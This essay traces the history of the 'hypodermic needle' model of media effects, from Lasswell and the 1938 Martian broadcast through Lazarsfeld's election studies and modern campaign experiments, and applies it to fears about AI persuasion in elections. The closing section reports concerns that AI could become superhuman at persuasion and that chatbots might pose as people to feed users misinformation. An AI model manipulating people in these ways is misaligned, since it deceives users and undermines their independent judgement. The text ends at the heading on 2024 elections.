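# The hypodermic needle model of media effects and fears of AI persuasion

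## What was the hypodermic needle model, and did anyone hold it?

The hypodermic needle model, or magic bullet theory, is the view that media messages affect everyone who receives them directly, quickly, strongly and in the same way. Communication textbooks date it to the years between the two world wars and present it as the field's first theory. In the usual telling, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University refuted it with studies of American voters from 1940 onward. They are said to have concluded instead that media have limited effects, mostly reinforcing the views people already have and seldom converting anyone. Critics have recently cited this account against fears that AI-generated misinformation, or an AI that argues better than any human, will easily sway publics and elections. The strength of that argument depends in part on whether there ever was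 such a theory for Lazarsfeld to refute.

Macmillan's textbook chapter *Research on Media Effects* describes the model as one in which media "shoot their potent effects directly into unsuspecting victims." This description combines several claims. In this model, the effect is direct, with nobody between the medium and the person to filter or repeat the message. It is immediate rather than building up over months. It is strong enough to change what people believe or do, and uniform, so everyone who gets the message changes in much the same way. The model also assumes that audiences are passive and isolated, neither arguing back nor discussing the message with family and workmates.

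Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. A rumour that sways a whole town through gossip has a strong but indirect effect. A broadcast that terrifies one listener in five has a strong and immediate effect, but not a uniform one. An experiment that compares the average opinion of people who saw an advertisement with that of similar people who did not tests the strength of the effect, though a small average effect can still include a large effect on a few people.

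The hypodermic model seemed plausible between the wars. Governments had run propaganda on an enormous scale during the First World War, and film and then radio later reached audiences of millions. Macmillan notes that some of the social scientists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States had watched Hitler use radio, film and print, and worried that popular media had similar power over Americans. Psychology offered two mechanisms for such power. Behaviourists described conduct as a set of responses to stimuli, so it was easy to think that the right stimulus would produce the wanted response. The older theory of suggestion was even closer to the hypodermic model. In *The Psychology of Suggestion* (1898), Boris Sidis described a process in which the subject "accepts uncritically the idea suggested to him" and carries it out almost automatically. About a decade later William McDougall, a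 founder of social psychology, defined suggestion as communication that leads people to accept a proposition with conviction but without logically adequate grounds.

This doctrine had wide support. Patrick Parsons's anthology *Early Media Effects Theory & the Suggestion Doctrine* (2024) gathers statements of it from Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon in France and from James Baldwin, Edward Ross and Floyd Allport in the United States. It contains more than thirty works, the latest from the mid-1930s. Communication History List's *New Open Access Book* (2025), which announced the anthology, remarks that a casual reader of the field's histories could think hardly anyone had studied media effects before the 1940s. But a theory of suggestion need not assume, as the hypodermic needle model does, that messages affect everyone alike. McDougall, for one, thought people's suggestibility depended on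 how much they knew about the matter, their temperament and the speaker's prestige.

### What Lasswell wrote

The book that textbooks most often name as the model's source is *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) by Harold Lasswell, then an assistant professor of political science at the University of Chicago. It deals with American, British, French and German propaganda in the First World War. It came out six years before Hitler took power, so Lasswell cannot have observed the Nazis' use of mass media in it, and accounts that have him studying Nazi films there are wrong. An older version of the page on the theory at Simply Psychology, an online study guide, traced the model both to this book and to observation of the Nazis' use of mass media. The newer version, *Hypodermic Needle Theory*, acknowledges that no one set the theory out as one formal model.

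Lasswell uses neither label where he lays out his general theory, and the theory fits the model badly. He defines propaganda narrowly, as the control of opinion by stories, rumours, reports, pictures and other symbols, and he calls its scope "limited though important". He thinks its success depends on conditions the propagandist does not control, such as traditional prejudices, existing ties between nations, and how irritable the public is. Without a favourable combination of social forces, he writes, the propagandist's skill "will go for nought". On his account, Allied efforts to discourage the Germans made little impression until 1918, when the blockade and the failure of that year's offensives had worn them down, and German agents failed to get India, Egypt, Ireland and Morocco to revolt.

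Lasswell also thinks different audiences need different messages. He advises the propagandist to find separate appeals for Protestants and Catholics, workers and financiers, farmers and city dwellers. A tale that the Kaiser spat three times whenever he saw the Union Jack might persuade people in Poplar, a poor district of London, but not in wealthy Belgravia, where a learned volume on the Kaiser's lust for war could be effective instead. Messages can also backfire. German officials expected outrage when they protested that Belgian civilians were sniping at their troops, but Americans admired the Belgians for their courage. Lasswell even concludes that persons are of "cardinal importance" as carriers of suggestion, because the British had succeeded in the United States by working chiefly through Americans. This is closer to the view that Lazarsfeld's group later set against the needle model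 than to the idea of a message going straight from the press to an isolated reader.

Still, it is easy to see why readers found the hypodermic needle model in Lasswell's book. In the closing chapter, he writes that President Wilson "brewed the subtle poison", which others then "injected into the veins of a staggering people". He repeats with approval the saying "Thoughts are Bullets", and he calls propaganda one of the most powerful instruments in the modern world, a "new hammer and anvil of social solidarity" that must weld millions of people into one mass. Lasswell therefore uses both the injection and the bullet metaphors and thinks propaganda can be very powerful, but he does not claim that it affects everyone directly, whatever the circumstances. He also acknowledges that its precise effect is "largely a matter of surmise", and that generalisations about public opinion survive because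 they are plausible, not because anyone has established them by experiment.

### The Martian broadcast

The standard example of the hypodermic needle model is a radio adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, which Orson Welles and his Mercury Theatre broadcast over the CBS network on 30 October 1938. Much of the first half imitated a dance programme interrupted by news bulletins reporting that Martians had landed in New Jersey. The next morning, newspapers described a nation in panic. The story is useful for teaching the model because, as usually told, a single broadcast made people flee their homes within the hour.

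Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, studied the episode with Hazel Gaudet and Herta Herzog and published the results in 1940 as *The Invasion from Mars*. Cantril estimated that about six million people heard the play. Using a national poll taken some weeks later, he estimated that 28 per cent of them took it for news and that 70 per cent of those were frightened or disturbed, or roughly 1.2 million people. That number made the book famous, but by Cantril's own estimates about four in five listeners were not frightened.

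Most of the study concerns the difference between the two groups. The researchers interviewed 135 people, most of them chosen because the broadcast had upset them. Some listeners realised from the broadcast itself that it was a play, because events moved too fast or because they recognised Welles's voice. Others checked a different station or the programme listings and calmed down. Some checked but stayed frightened because they read whatever they found as confirmation. One person saw a street full of cars and concluded that everybody was fleeing, while another saw an empty street and concluded that the Martians had destroyed the roads. The rest never checked. People who tuned in after the opening announcement were more likely to believe the broadcast, as were people with less schooling. Cantril also cited personal insecurity, the influence of frightened friends and relatives, and the timing,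 since the Munich crisis a month earlier had accustomed Americans to grave bulletins from abroad. This is a theory of conditional effects, published before Lazarsfeld's first election study.

Historians have since disputed the scale of the panic as well. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013) that few people were listening. The C. E. Hooper company telephoned about 5,000 households that evening for its ratings, and only 2 per cent reported having the play on; a popular comedy show was running on another network. The poll behind Cantril's estimate came after weeks of publicity, which may have led people to remember hearing a broadcast they had only read about. His total also counted people who were merely "excited" or "disturbed" together with the terrified. Newspapers had a motive to make radio look irresponsible, since it was taking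 their advertising. For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read some two thousand letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the federal regulator. He found scattered people who had been badly frightened, but no mass flight.

The Hooper figure is not conclusive either, because a telephone survey misses homes without telephones, of which there were many in 1938. Still, the evidence best supports the view that a small share of a modest audience was frightened, some of them seriously. The standard illustration of the model therefore fails, because Cantril's data contradict the claim that listeners reacted uniformly, and later work suggests the total effect was much smaller than the legend holds.

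### Who made the model?

If neither Lasswell nor Cantril held the model, the belief that it once dominated the field needs another explanation. Pooley traces it to the short history of the field that opens *Personal Influence* (1955), by Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld. The book is best known for the two-step flow, the hypothesis that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to other people by conversation. In the opening history, Katz and Lazarsfeld wrote that earlier thinkers had imagined an atomised mass of millions on one side and all-powerful media on the other, with every message acting as a direct stimulus that would bring an immediate response. This description contains nearly every part of the needle model, though it doesn't mention hypodermic needles or magic bullets. Katz and Lazarsfeld also presented it as a summary of what a whole generation had thought, without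 showing that any one scholar had defended all of it.

Pooley argues in *Fifteen Pages that Shook the Field* (2006) that this brief account has shaped the field's understanding of its own past more than anything published before or since. In the account, a loose body of prewar thought naively held that media are powerful, and rigorous research then disproved it. Pooley traces important elements of this narrative to the sociologist Edward Shils. He also stresses how much Lazarsfeld tailored the framing of his results to his audience, a point Pooley develops in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023). From the late 1930s to the early 1950s, Lazarsfeld worked with much the same findings, that several conditions complicate persuasion by media but that it can succeed when campaigners pair it with face-to-face contact. He first used these findings to promote educational radio, where they served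 as guidance on making broadcasts persuasive. By 1955, readers took them to mean that media persuade rather little. Both framings are faithful to the findings, but only the later one depends on the claim that earlier thinkers naively believed media were powerful.

The theory's labels came later, from people who rejected it. Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who codified the limited-effects view in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), wrote of a shift away from the idea of a "hypodermic effect". According to the teaching site Media Studies, Wilbur Schramm, who did much to establish communication as a university subject, named the idea "Bullet Theory" in 1971 while dismissing it. Textbooks then settled the order in which this history is told. Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* leads students through eleven classic books from the 1920s onward, and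 online study guides still cite Lowery for the model's definition.

In her chapter *Remembering the Straw Man* (2008), Deborah Lubken traces the word "hypodermic" through the field's literature and argues that the model is a straw man, which its opponents constructed in order to refute it. EBSCO's reference entry *Hypodermic needle theory* also reports that historical study has called into question whether the theory was ever a real stage of research.

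Jeffery Bineham had reached a subtler position twenty years earlier. In *A Historical Account of the Hypodermic Model in Mass Communication* (1988), he compared scholars' histories of the field and showed that they vary with the scholars' own commitments. Whether a writer finds a hypodermic era in the past depends largely on what that writer thinks mass communication is and what research on it is for. Later work supports him. In *Unseeing propaganda*, the media scholar Victor Pickard argues that research should return to the social harms of profit-driven media, and he accordingly describes the turn to limited effects as a "convenient" one that led scholars away from a serious study of propaganda already under way in the 1920s. Someone who sees the same turn as the arrival of proper measurement will describe it as progress from speculation to science. The "limited effects model" also has an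 uncertain origin. Simonson argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Limited Effects Model* that it was partly a rhetorical invention of its critics in the 1970s and 1980s.

A belief can be widespread without anyone having written it up as a theory, and many people between the wars did think propaganda immensely powerful. In July 1918 the *New York Tribune* described the public mind as a pool into which the trained propagandist drops phrases like acids. It said he knows the reaction beforehand, much as a biologist can make a thousand crustaceans rush to one side of a bowl with a drop of a chemical. This is almost all of the needle model, in which effects are immediate, strong and uniform. Lasswell quoted the passage as an example of how people credited propagandists with omniscience. He also reported that German officers blamed their defeat on Allied propaganda, a claim the public found plausible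 because governments had spent the war warning people against the enemy's lies. He remarked that a defeated country naturally exaggerates the influence of propaganda.

Official spending on propaganda is weaker evidence than it seems that officials held the hypodermic needle model. The American propaganda bureau, the Committee on Public Information, put out 75 million copies of its booklets at home, so its officials clearly believed that print could have some effect. But they also had 75,000 volunteers give some 755,000 short speeches in person, in 5,200 communities, and they wouldn't have gone to that trouble if they thought the printed message alone would convert everyone it reached.

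Lubken is right, or nearly right, about the scholars, and Katz and Lazarsfeld did not invent the climate of opinion they described, but they misled later readers by conflating it with the scholars' views. This affects what it means to call the model "discredited". If the word means that researchers once defended the model and that evidence forced them to give it up, the claim is doubtful, since it is hard to name anyone who defended it in full. If it means only that the model is false, the claim is true but not very informative, because the model combines several claims and fails if any one of them does. Evidence that listeners differ is enough to refute it, but doesn't establish how strongly a message moves the people it does move. Cantril's figures illustrate this even if they are too high. If one hour of radio really had frightened 1.2 million people and left nearly five million unmoved,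 the hypodermic needle model would be false, but the broadcast would still have had an enormous effect.

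## What did research on media effects find instead?

Textbooks credit *The People's Choice* (1944) with refuting the hypodermic needle model, but Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet designed the study to find out how people make up their minds in an election, not to test the model. In Erie County, Ohio, they followed the 1940 presidential campaign, in which Franklin Roosevelt sought a third term against the Republican Wendell Willkie. The county had about 43,000 inhabitants, divided between farms and the industrial town of Sandusky, and had voted much as the nation did in every presidential election of the century.

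### Erie County, 1940

In May 1940 interviewers called at every fourth house and assembled a representative list of some 3,000 people. They interviewed a panel of 600 of these people seven times between May and November. Repeated questioning might change how people vote, so the researchers also interviewed three matched groups of 600, once each, in July, August and October. Lowery and De Fleur report that these groups' answers hardly differed from the panel's.

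A panel can detect changes that ordinary polls miss. In October, 42 per cent of the panel members who had a preference meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41 per cent of those who voted did so. But 13 per cent of the people interviewed did something other than what they had said a few weeks earlier. Their changes nearly cancelled out, so two separate polls would have suggested that almost nobody had changed their plans. Over the whole campaign, according to *Panelové šetření* by the sociologist Hynek Jeřábek (2000), about half the voters backed one party from May onward, 28 per cent began undecided and settled later, 15 per cent wavered and came back, and 8 per cent changed party.

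Lazarsfeld and his colleagues' best-known figures come from comparing each person's voting intention in May and in October with a score for political predisposition. They based the score only on economic status, religion, and residence in town or country. A rich Protestant farmer scored as strongly Republican and a poor Catholic labourer in Sandusky as strongly Democratic. This crude index predicted votes rather well, with 74 per cent of the most Republican group voting Republican and 83 per cent of the most Democratic group voting Democratic.

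| Intention in May | October: fits predisposition | October: against predisposition | October: undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits predisposition | 36% (reinforcement) | 2% (conversion) | 3% (partial conversion) |
| Against predisposition | 3% (reconversion) | 17% (reinforcement) | 3% (partial conversion) |
| Undecided | 14% (activation) | 6% (conversion) | 16% (no effect) |

In total, the campaign reinforced 53 per cent, activated 14 per cent and converted 8 per cent. "Conversion" here means ending up against one's social background rather than switching party, and three quarters of these converts had been undecided in May. A separate count of people who changed party also came to 8 per cent. Lowery and De Fleur conflate the two when they write that about 8 per cent "made a switch".

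The 53 per cent is even harder to interpret, because it includes everyone whose intention was the same in May and October. Lazarsfeld and colleagues called the figure a maximum. They acknowledged that reinforcement was the only effect the campaign could have had on these people, but they could not be sure it had reinforced all of them. All of Erie County lived through the campaign, so the study had no comparable group who missed it. It therefore cannot show what the same people would have done without a campaign, which is necessary to measure a persuasive effect in the strict sense.

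Conversion was rare because the campaign mostly reached people who had already decided. In the last twelve days before the election, about half the panel had heard no political talk on the radio, and about half had read no front-page campaign story. People who followed the campaign in one medium tended to follow it in the others, and most of them had already made up their minds. About two thirds of the steady partisans saw or heard more of their own side's propaganda than the other side's. The people campaign managers most wanted to reach paid the least attention.

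Propaganda from the other side did seem to have some effect on the people it reached. People exposed mostly to opposing material voted against their predisposition more often than similar people who were not, though some may have sought it out because they were already moving towards that side. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues also thought that reinforcement depended on competition. They believed that relatively few people would keep their opinions under a constant stream of hostile argument, and that where one party monopolised the media, the opposition might shrink to its most committed supporters.

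### Opinion leaders and the Decatur study

When the interviewers asked about recent political communication, people mentioned talks with friends, relatives and acquaintances more often than radio or print. Six panel members who had said in October that they would not vote did vote in November, all for the Republican, and all six said that a party worker had called on them at the last minute. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalls that the researchers then suspected that people who influenced others in this way took in more political news than the people they influenced, an idea that became the two-step flow. Lazarsfeld's group thought a friend might succeed where a broadcast failed because a friend can reach people who ignore the campaign, can change approach on meeting resistance, and doesn't usually seem to be selling anything.

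But the Erie study had not been designed to test this, and it could not connect particular leaders with the people they had influenced. The researchers designed a second study, in Decatur, Illinois, to do so. In June and August 1945, interviewers asked more than 700 women about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. If a woman had recently changed her mind or tried something new, they asked who had influenced her, then tried to find that person and check her account. The sociologist C. Wright Mills ran the fieldwork. Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* describes him worrying that the study would flop, and frantically rewriting questions in August to track opinion about the atomic bombings and Japan's surrender as the news broke.

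In *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld described opinion leaders as ordinary people whose influence was mostly confined to one subject. People who consulted a woman about clothes did not necessarily consult her about foreign policy. Two years later, Katz reviewed the follow-up research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined".

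*What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) surveyed the field before Klapper's 1960 book, which did the most to establish the idea of limited effects. In the book, he argued that mass communication does not ordinarily change its audience by itself. It works alongside other influences, such as what people already believe, what they choose to hear and remember, and the groups they belong to, so it usually reinforces existing views. This claim was conditional, because Klapper allowed for exceptions where the other influences were absent or themselves favoured change. He also warned readers against blindly minimising what media could do. The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi notes that his conclusions left room for indirect and long-term effects.

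### Gitlin's objection

By the 1970s many scholars thought the doctrine had hidden more than it explained. The sociologist Todd Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, objected that Lazarsfeld's school counted an effect only when someone changed her mind within a few months and could say why. A woman who kept her opinion counted as uninfluenced, even if the press had supplied that opinion or persuaded her to keep it. Gitlin also thought the Decatur study had mistaken the channel for the source. Its interviewers identified experts on public affairs by asking who kept up with the news, then credited those experts with influence. He compared this to studying how streets affect mortality during a flood, when the streets only carry the water. He added that the fieldwork came before television.

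The Erie data partly support Gitlin's point about time. Of the people who had voted Democratic in 1936, 21 per cent had left the party before the first interview in May 1940, and only another 8 per cent left during the campaign. People left faster per month during the campaign, but most of those who left had done so before the panel began. The panel could not show whether newspapers and radio contributed to those earlier departures. Katz and Lazarsfeld had conceded much of this, mainly in footnotes, where they warned against using the media's effects in a short campaign to judge their power over years. The encyclopedia article *Communication, Mass* likewise connects the findings of limited effects with methods that researchers used mainly to study specific messages and short-term effects.

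Gitlin goes further in discussing the Decatur figures. Katz and Lazarsfeld had reported that 58 per cent of the women's changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact they could remember, and that many of these changes depended on the mass media. Gitlin calls this finding "extraordinary" and thinks it discredits the two-step flow and is consistent with the old hypodermic theory. He is right that it discredits the two-step flow as a general law of political opinion, because most of the recorded changes did not fit it. Katz and Lazarsfeld's theoretical conclusions do not reflect that.

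The second half does not follow. The 58 per cent is a share of changes, so it does not measure how many women changed their minds or how many heard the same news and did not. It is evidence that media influence can be direct, but the hypodermic needle model also requires the influence to be strong and uniform. Forgotten conversations may also have inflated the figure. When interviewers traced the people involved in alleged influence on public affairs, only 37 per cent of the supposed influencers and 38 per cent of the supposedly influenced confirmed their part, far fewer than for shopping or fashion. Gitlin takes these low rates as further evidence against personal influence, but they are at least as good a reason to distrust Decatur women's memories of where their political opinions came from, including those behind the 58 per cent.

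### Setting the agenda

The early designs could hardly have detected agenda-setting, the power of media to influence which issues people think important. A voter who meant to vote for Roosevelt in both May and October would count as reinforced in the Erie table, even if she had come to care more about the war than about unemployment. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues did come close to the idea. They wrote that where media had converted anyone, it was by redefining the issues, so that something people had barely thought about, such as the third term, came to matter more.

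Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 campaign, and compared the answers with the space and time that news media gave each issue. The correlation was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. It doesn't show which way the influence runs, since editors also try to print what readers care about. To address this problem, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran an experiment, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, and chose the week of publication at random. Over the following week, the stories increased social media posts on the subject by a total of about 63 per cent of a normal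 day's volume.

Media may also have more direct power when an issue is new. Gitlin quotes a later passage by Klapper, who was by then head of research at the broadcaster CBS, about Fidel Castro. Klapper guessed that a few months before Castro took power, fewer than 2 per cent of Americans knew his name. A year later the public knew a good deal about him and held rather similar opinions, which could hardly have come from anywhere but the media. On a new subject like this, neither people nor their opinion leaders have an earlier view to defend. The example only illustrates the point and doesn't measure the effect, but it is a reason to be careful about extending findings on long-established party loyalties to new issues.

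### Experiments on campaigns

Randomised experiments provide the comparison group that the Erie panel lacked. If researchers decide by lot who receives a message, the two groups should differ only by chance, and any difference in their later opinions or votes that is too large to be chance is the persuasive effect. Political scientists have run many such experiments since the late 1990s, and the results mostly support the sceptics on the central question of whether messages change votes in a general election.

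Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Most tested canvassing, telephone calls or mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. They also found some in general elections when campaigns contacted people months ahead and measured the result immediately, but these effects had faded by election day. The findings raise doubts about the two-step flow too, because a visit from a canvasser is personal contact. Perhaps friends and relatives in Erie County were persuasive because of their relationship with the voter, or perhaps people overrate the influence of conversations when they explain their own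 votes. The canvassing experiments can't show which explanation is right.

*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context...* (2020) reports 59 experiments that Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 49 advertisements and about 34,000 people. Seeing an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Voting intention shifted by 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack and promotional advertisements had similar effects, as did advertisements early and late in the campaign, and the effects differed little among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some individuals may still have reacted strongly.

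Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested much heavier exposure than a single viewing in *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (2023). For eight months before the 2020 election, a programme costing 8.9 million dollars showed anti-Trump and pro-Biden advertisements to about 1.7 million voters in five battleground states, an average of 754 advertisements each. Turnout did not change on average. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people the campaign's model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, and the gap between the two groups was just large enough to be statistically significant. The researchers used public records, which show who voted but not for whom, so they could measure the advertisements' effect on turnout but not on which candidate people chose.

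*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. Most presidential advertisements had gone to each party's own supporters, and many asked for money. Lazarsfeld's group found a similar pattern of exposure in 1940, though in 2020 the campaigns did the selecting as well as the voters. The experiment removed both sides' advertisements at once, so effects in opposite directions might have cancelled out, and users still encountered the campaign elsewhere.

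### Fox News and Nazi radio

All these experiments add or remove a few messages in contests where both sides are already campaigning heavily. They don't test the effect of a new channel that leans one way every day for years. Researchers can rarely assign such a channel at random, but the early spread of the conservative Fox News Channel came close to random. Cable companies introduced it in about a fifth of American towns between 1996 and 2000. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found no sign that these towns had already been moving towards the Republicans, once they allowed for differences between towns and cable systems. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), they compared the votes of more than 9,000 towns and estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available.

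That effect sounds as small as an advertisement's, but most people in those towns did not watch the channel. Researchers estimate the effect on viewers by dividing the shift in the vote by the share of people who watched and were not already going to vote that way. If a channel adds half a percentage point to a party's vote, a tenth of the town watches, and half of those viewers would have voted for the party anyway, then it has persuaded one in ten of the other viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan put the figure between 3 and 28 per cent, depending on how they measured the audience. That range is wide, and the method relies on the towns being comparable, but even the lower end implies more persuasion than most campaign experiments have found.

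Radio in Germany is a harder case, and close to the fears that made the hypodermic needle model plausible. Scholars who studied the Nazi regime in the 1940s tended to play down the influence of propaganda. According to *Communication, Mass*, they concluded that mass persuasion mattered less once a dictator had seized power and that ideology did little to sustain German morale. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and colleagues, compared places with different radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasting, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, radio helped the Nazis in the last competitive election and later helped them recruit party members. It also increased denunciations of Jews. But anti-Semitic broadcasts worked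 best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and they reduced support for Nazi policies where it had little.

### Which parts of the model fail

The evidence most thoroughly refutes the hypodermic needle model's claim that media affect everyone in the same way. Audiences in Erie County differed by class, religion and interest, and in Germany the same broadcasts pushed different towns in opposite directions. The claim that effects are very strong fails for ordinary campaign messages in general elections, where party loyalties are firm and rivals answer each other. It is much less clear that it fails for years of one-sided coverage, for unfamiliar issues, or for a state with a media monopoly. The evidence also counts against the claim that media change people quickly, since quick effects tend to fade. The claim that media can influence people without an intermediary survives in a weaker form,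 because the two-step flow describes only one route, and the Decatur figures themselves suggest that it was not the main one in politics.

A small average effect can also have a large result. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters, fewer than one in 20,000 Florida voters, had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. No poll or laboratory study could have detected a shift that small. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained Bush more than 10,000 votes in the state. Elections this close are rare, however, and a small effect can decide one only if the message reaches enough people and the other side does not match it.

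## How is this history used against fears about AI, and what happened in elections?

Fears about AI and elections grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request. Other systems soon produced realistic pictures, voices and video. People worried that propagandists would flood the internet with falsehoods at almost no cost, make deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) that nobody could tell from real recordings, and write a different message for every voter. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The computer scientist Hany Farid, more guarded, was certain that such material would affect the election but did not know how much, as he wrote in his half of a debate,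 Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024).

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have very strange results. His prediction is about how persuasive AI can become, so it could be true even if large amounts of fake news turned out to be harmless.

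Many AI researchers are worried too. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cite a large survey in which 79 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends, and 86 per cent about the spread of false information. The survey measured concern rather than the probability of harm, and people who build language models are not necessarily experts on how voters decide.

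None of these fears depends on the hypodermic needle model, because even a small average effect can decide a close election. To answer the strongest versions of these fears, sceptics need evidence that AI's total effect will also be small.

### The sceptics' argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, offered such evidence early on, and Simon and Altay's essay later extended the case to elections. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

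1. A message can affect an election only if voters see it and it then changes what they think or do.
2. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, more realistic and easier to tailor, but it does not give voters more attention or a greater appetite for falsehood, and it does not make them cheaper to reach.
3. Political messages that do reach voters seldom change their choices, whoever or whatever composes them.
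4. Therefore AI will change elections little.

The argument about quantity is that consumption of misinformation depends more on demand than on supply. False stories were free and plentiful before AI, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. Most are consumed by a small, vocal group whose strong partisanship or distrust of institutions leads them to seek out such stories. Simon, Altay and Mercier also point to conspiracy theories, which are easy to find online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries. That suggests that people's experience of their own institutions affects belief more than supply does.

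Simon, Altay and Mercier note that Photoshop has made convincing fakes possible for decades, and that propagandists often don't bother to make them, because a genuine photograph with a false caption is good enough if it supports a story the audience already likes. Honest publishers can use AI too. Because reliable content is so much more common than misinformation, they argue that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before the balance shifted toward misinformation. That figure covers everything people read, so it is less reassuring about one well-made fake released two days before a vote. Simon and Altay also concede that propagandists have less reason to settle for crude fakes when a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make, but they consider it an open question whether the polished version persuades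 more people.

The main obstacle to personalisation is the cost of reaching people. A campaign may be able to write a million different messages for almost nothing, but it still has to pay a platform to show them, and it needs accurate information about each recipient. Simon and Altay report that data on voters are patchy, that people dislike messages tailored too closely to them, and that in US experiments, targeting on more than a few attributes brings diminishing returns.

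These limits do not apply equally to every use of AI. Weak demand limits the spread of material that people must seek out or choose to share, but it is much less of an obstacle for a party that can buy advertisements, because people watching a football match will see them whether or not they want to. The cost of reaching people limits advertisers, but it does not limit a chatbot that voters already choose to consult.

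In their 2023 paper, Simon, Altay and Mercier discussed conversation with AI only in a footnote. They wrote that chatbots might pose as real people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, but they considered this entirely speculative. By 2025, Simon and Altay had included relationships between people and AI among the six fears they addressed. They also accepted that discussions with language models can significantly change opinions, though they stressed that experimenters had paid people to take part. They based part of their reassurance on an international survey in which only 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, and only 7 per cent used it for that. Those figures date from 2024, when the technology was young, and Simon and Altay expect AI to gain trust as it becomes more accurate.

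### Third-person effects and technology panics

Simon and Altay appeal to the history of media research when they write that communication and political science "have long moved away" from models such as the hypodermic needle. This oversimplifies the history, since it is hard to find a scholar who held the model in full. But their case rests mainly on recent experiments with canvassing and advertising, which are just as informative whatever earlier scholars believed. They occasionally overstate what those experiments show. For example, they cite a campaign that showed voters an average of 754 advertisements as evidence that even repeated exposure has minimal impact, although that study measured turnout, not choice of candidate.

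They also use older research to explain why the fears are so common. The third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described in 1983, is the tendency to think that media influence other people more easily than oneself. Someone who feels sure of spotting a deepfake may still expect millions of others to fall for it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a Marist survey from March 2026 in which 85 per cent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. That result is compatible with the effect but does not test it, because the question did not cover whether respondents expected to be fooled themselves.

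Even a clear third-person effect would not show that the fear is wrong. If most people think they are harder to influence than average, their mistake may be underestimating their own susceptibility rather than overestimating everyone else's. A belief can also be true even if it comes from a psychological bias.

Simon and Altay also describe the alarm about AI as a case of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions repeatedly and unproductively overreact to new technologies. If people raised much the same fears about earlier media and were mostly wrong, their alarm about AI is little evidence on its own that the fears are justified this time.

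This history is equally weak evidence that fears about AI are exaggerated, because that conclusion assumes that whatever limited the older media will limit AI too. In election campaigns, those limits included firm party loyalties, inattention, and opponents who answered back. An AI-generated television advertisement faces all of these limits, but a system that people consult daily and that can respond to each person's own reasons may not. Past panics are also a biased sample, because people tend to reserve the word "panic" for alarms that proved false. Interwar fears about radio look exaggerated in the case of the Martian broadcast, but less so in the case of Germany after January 1933. Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

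### The elections of 2024

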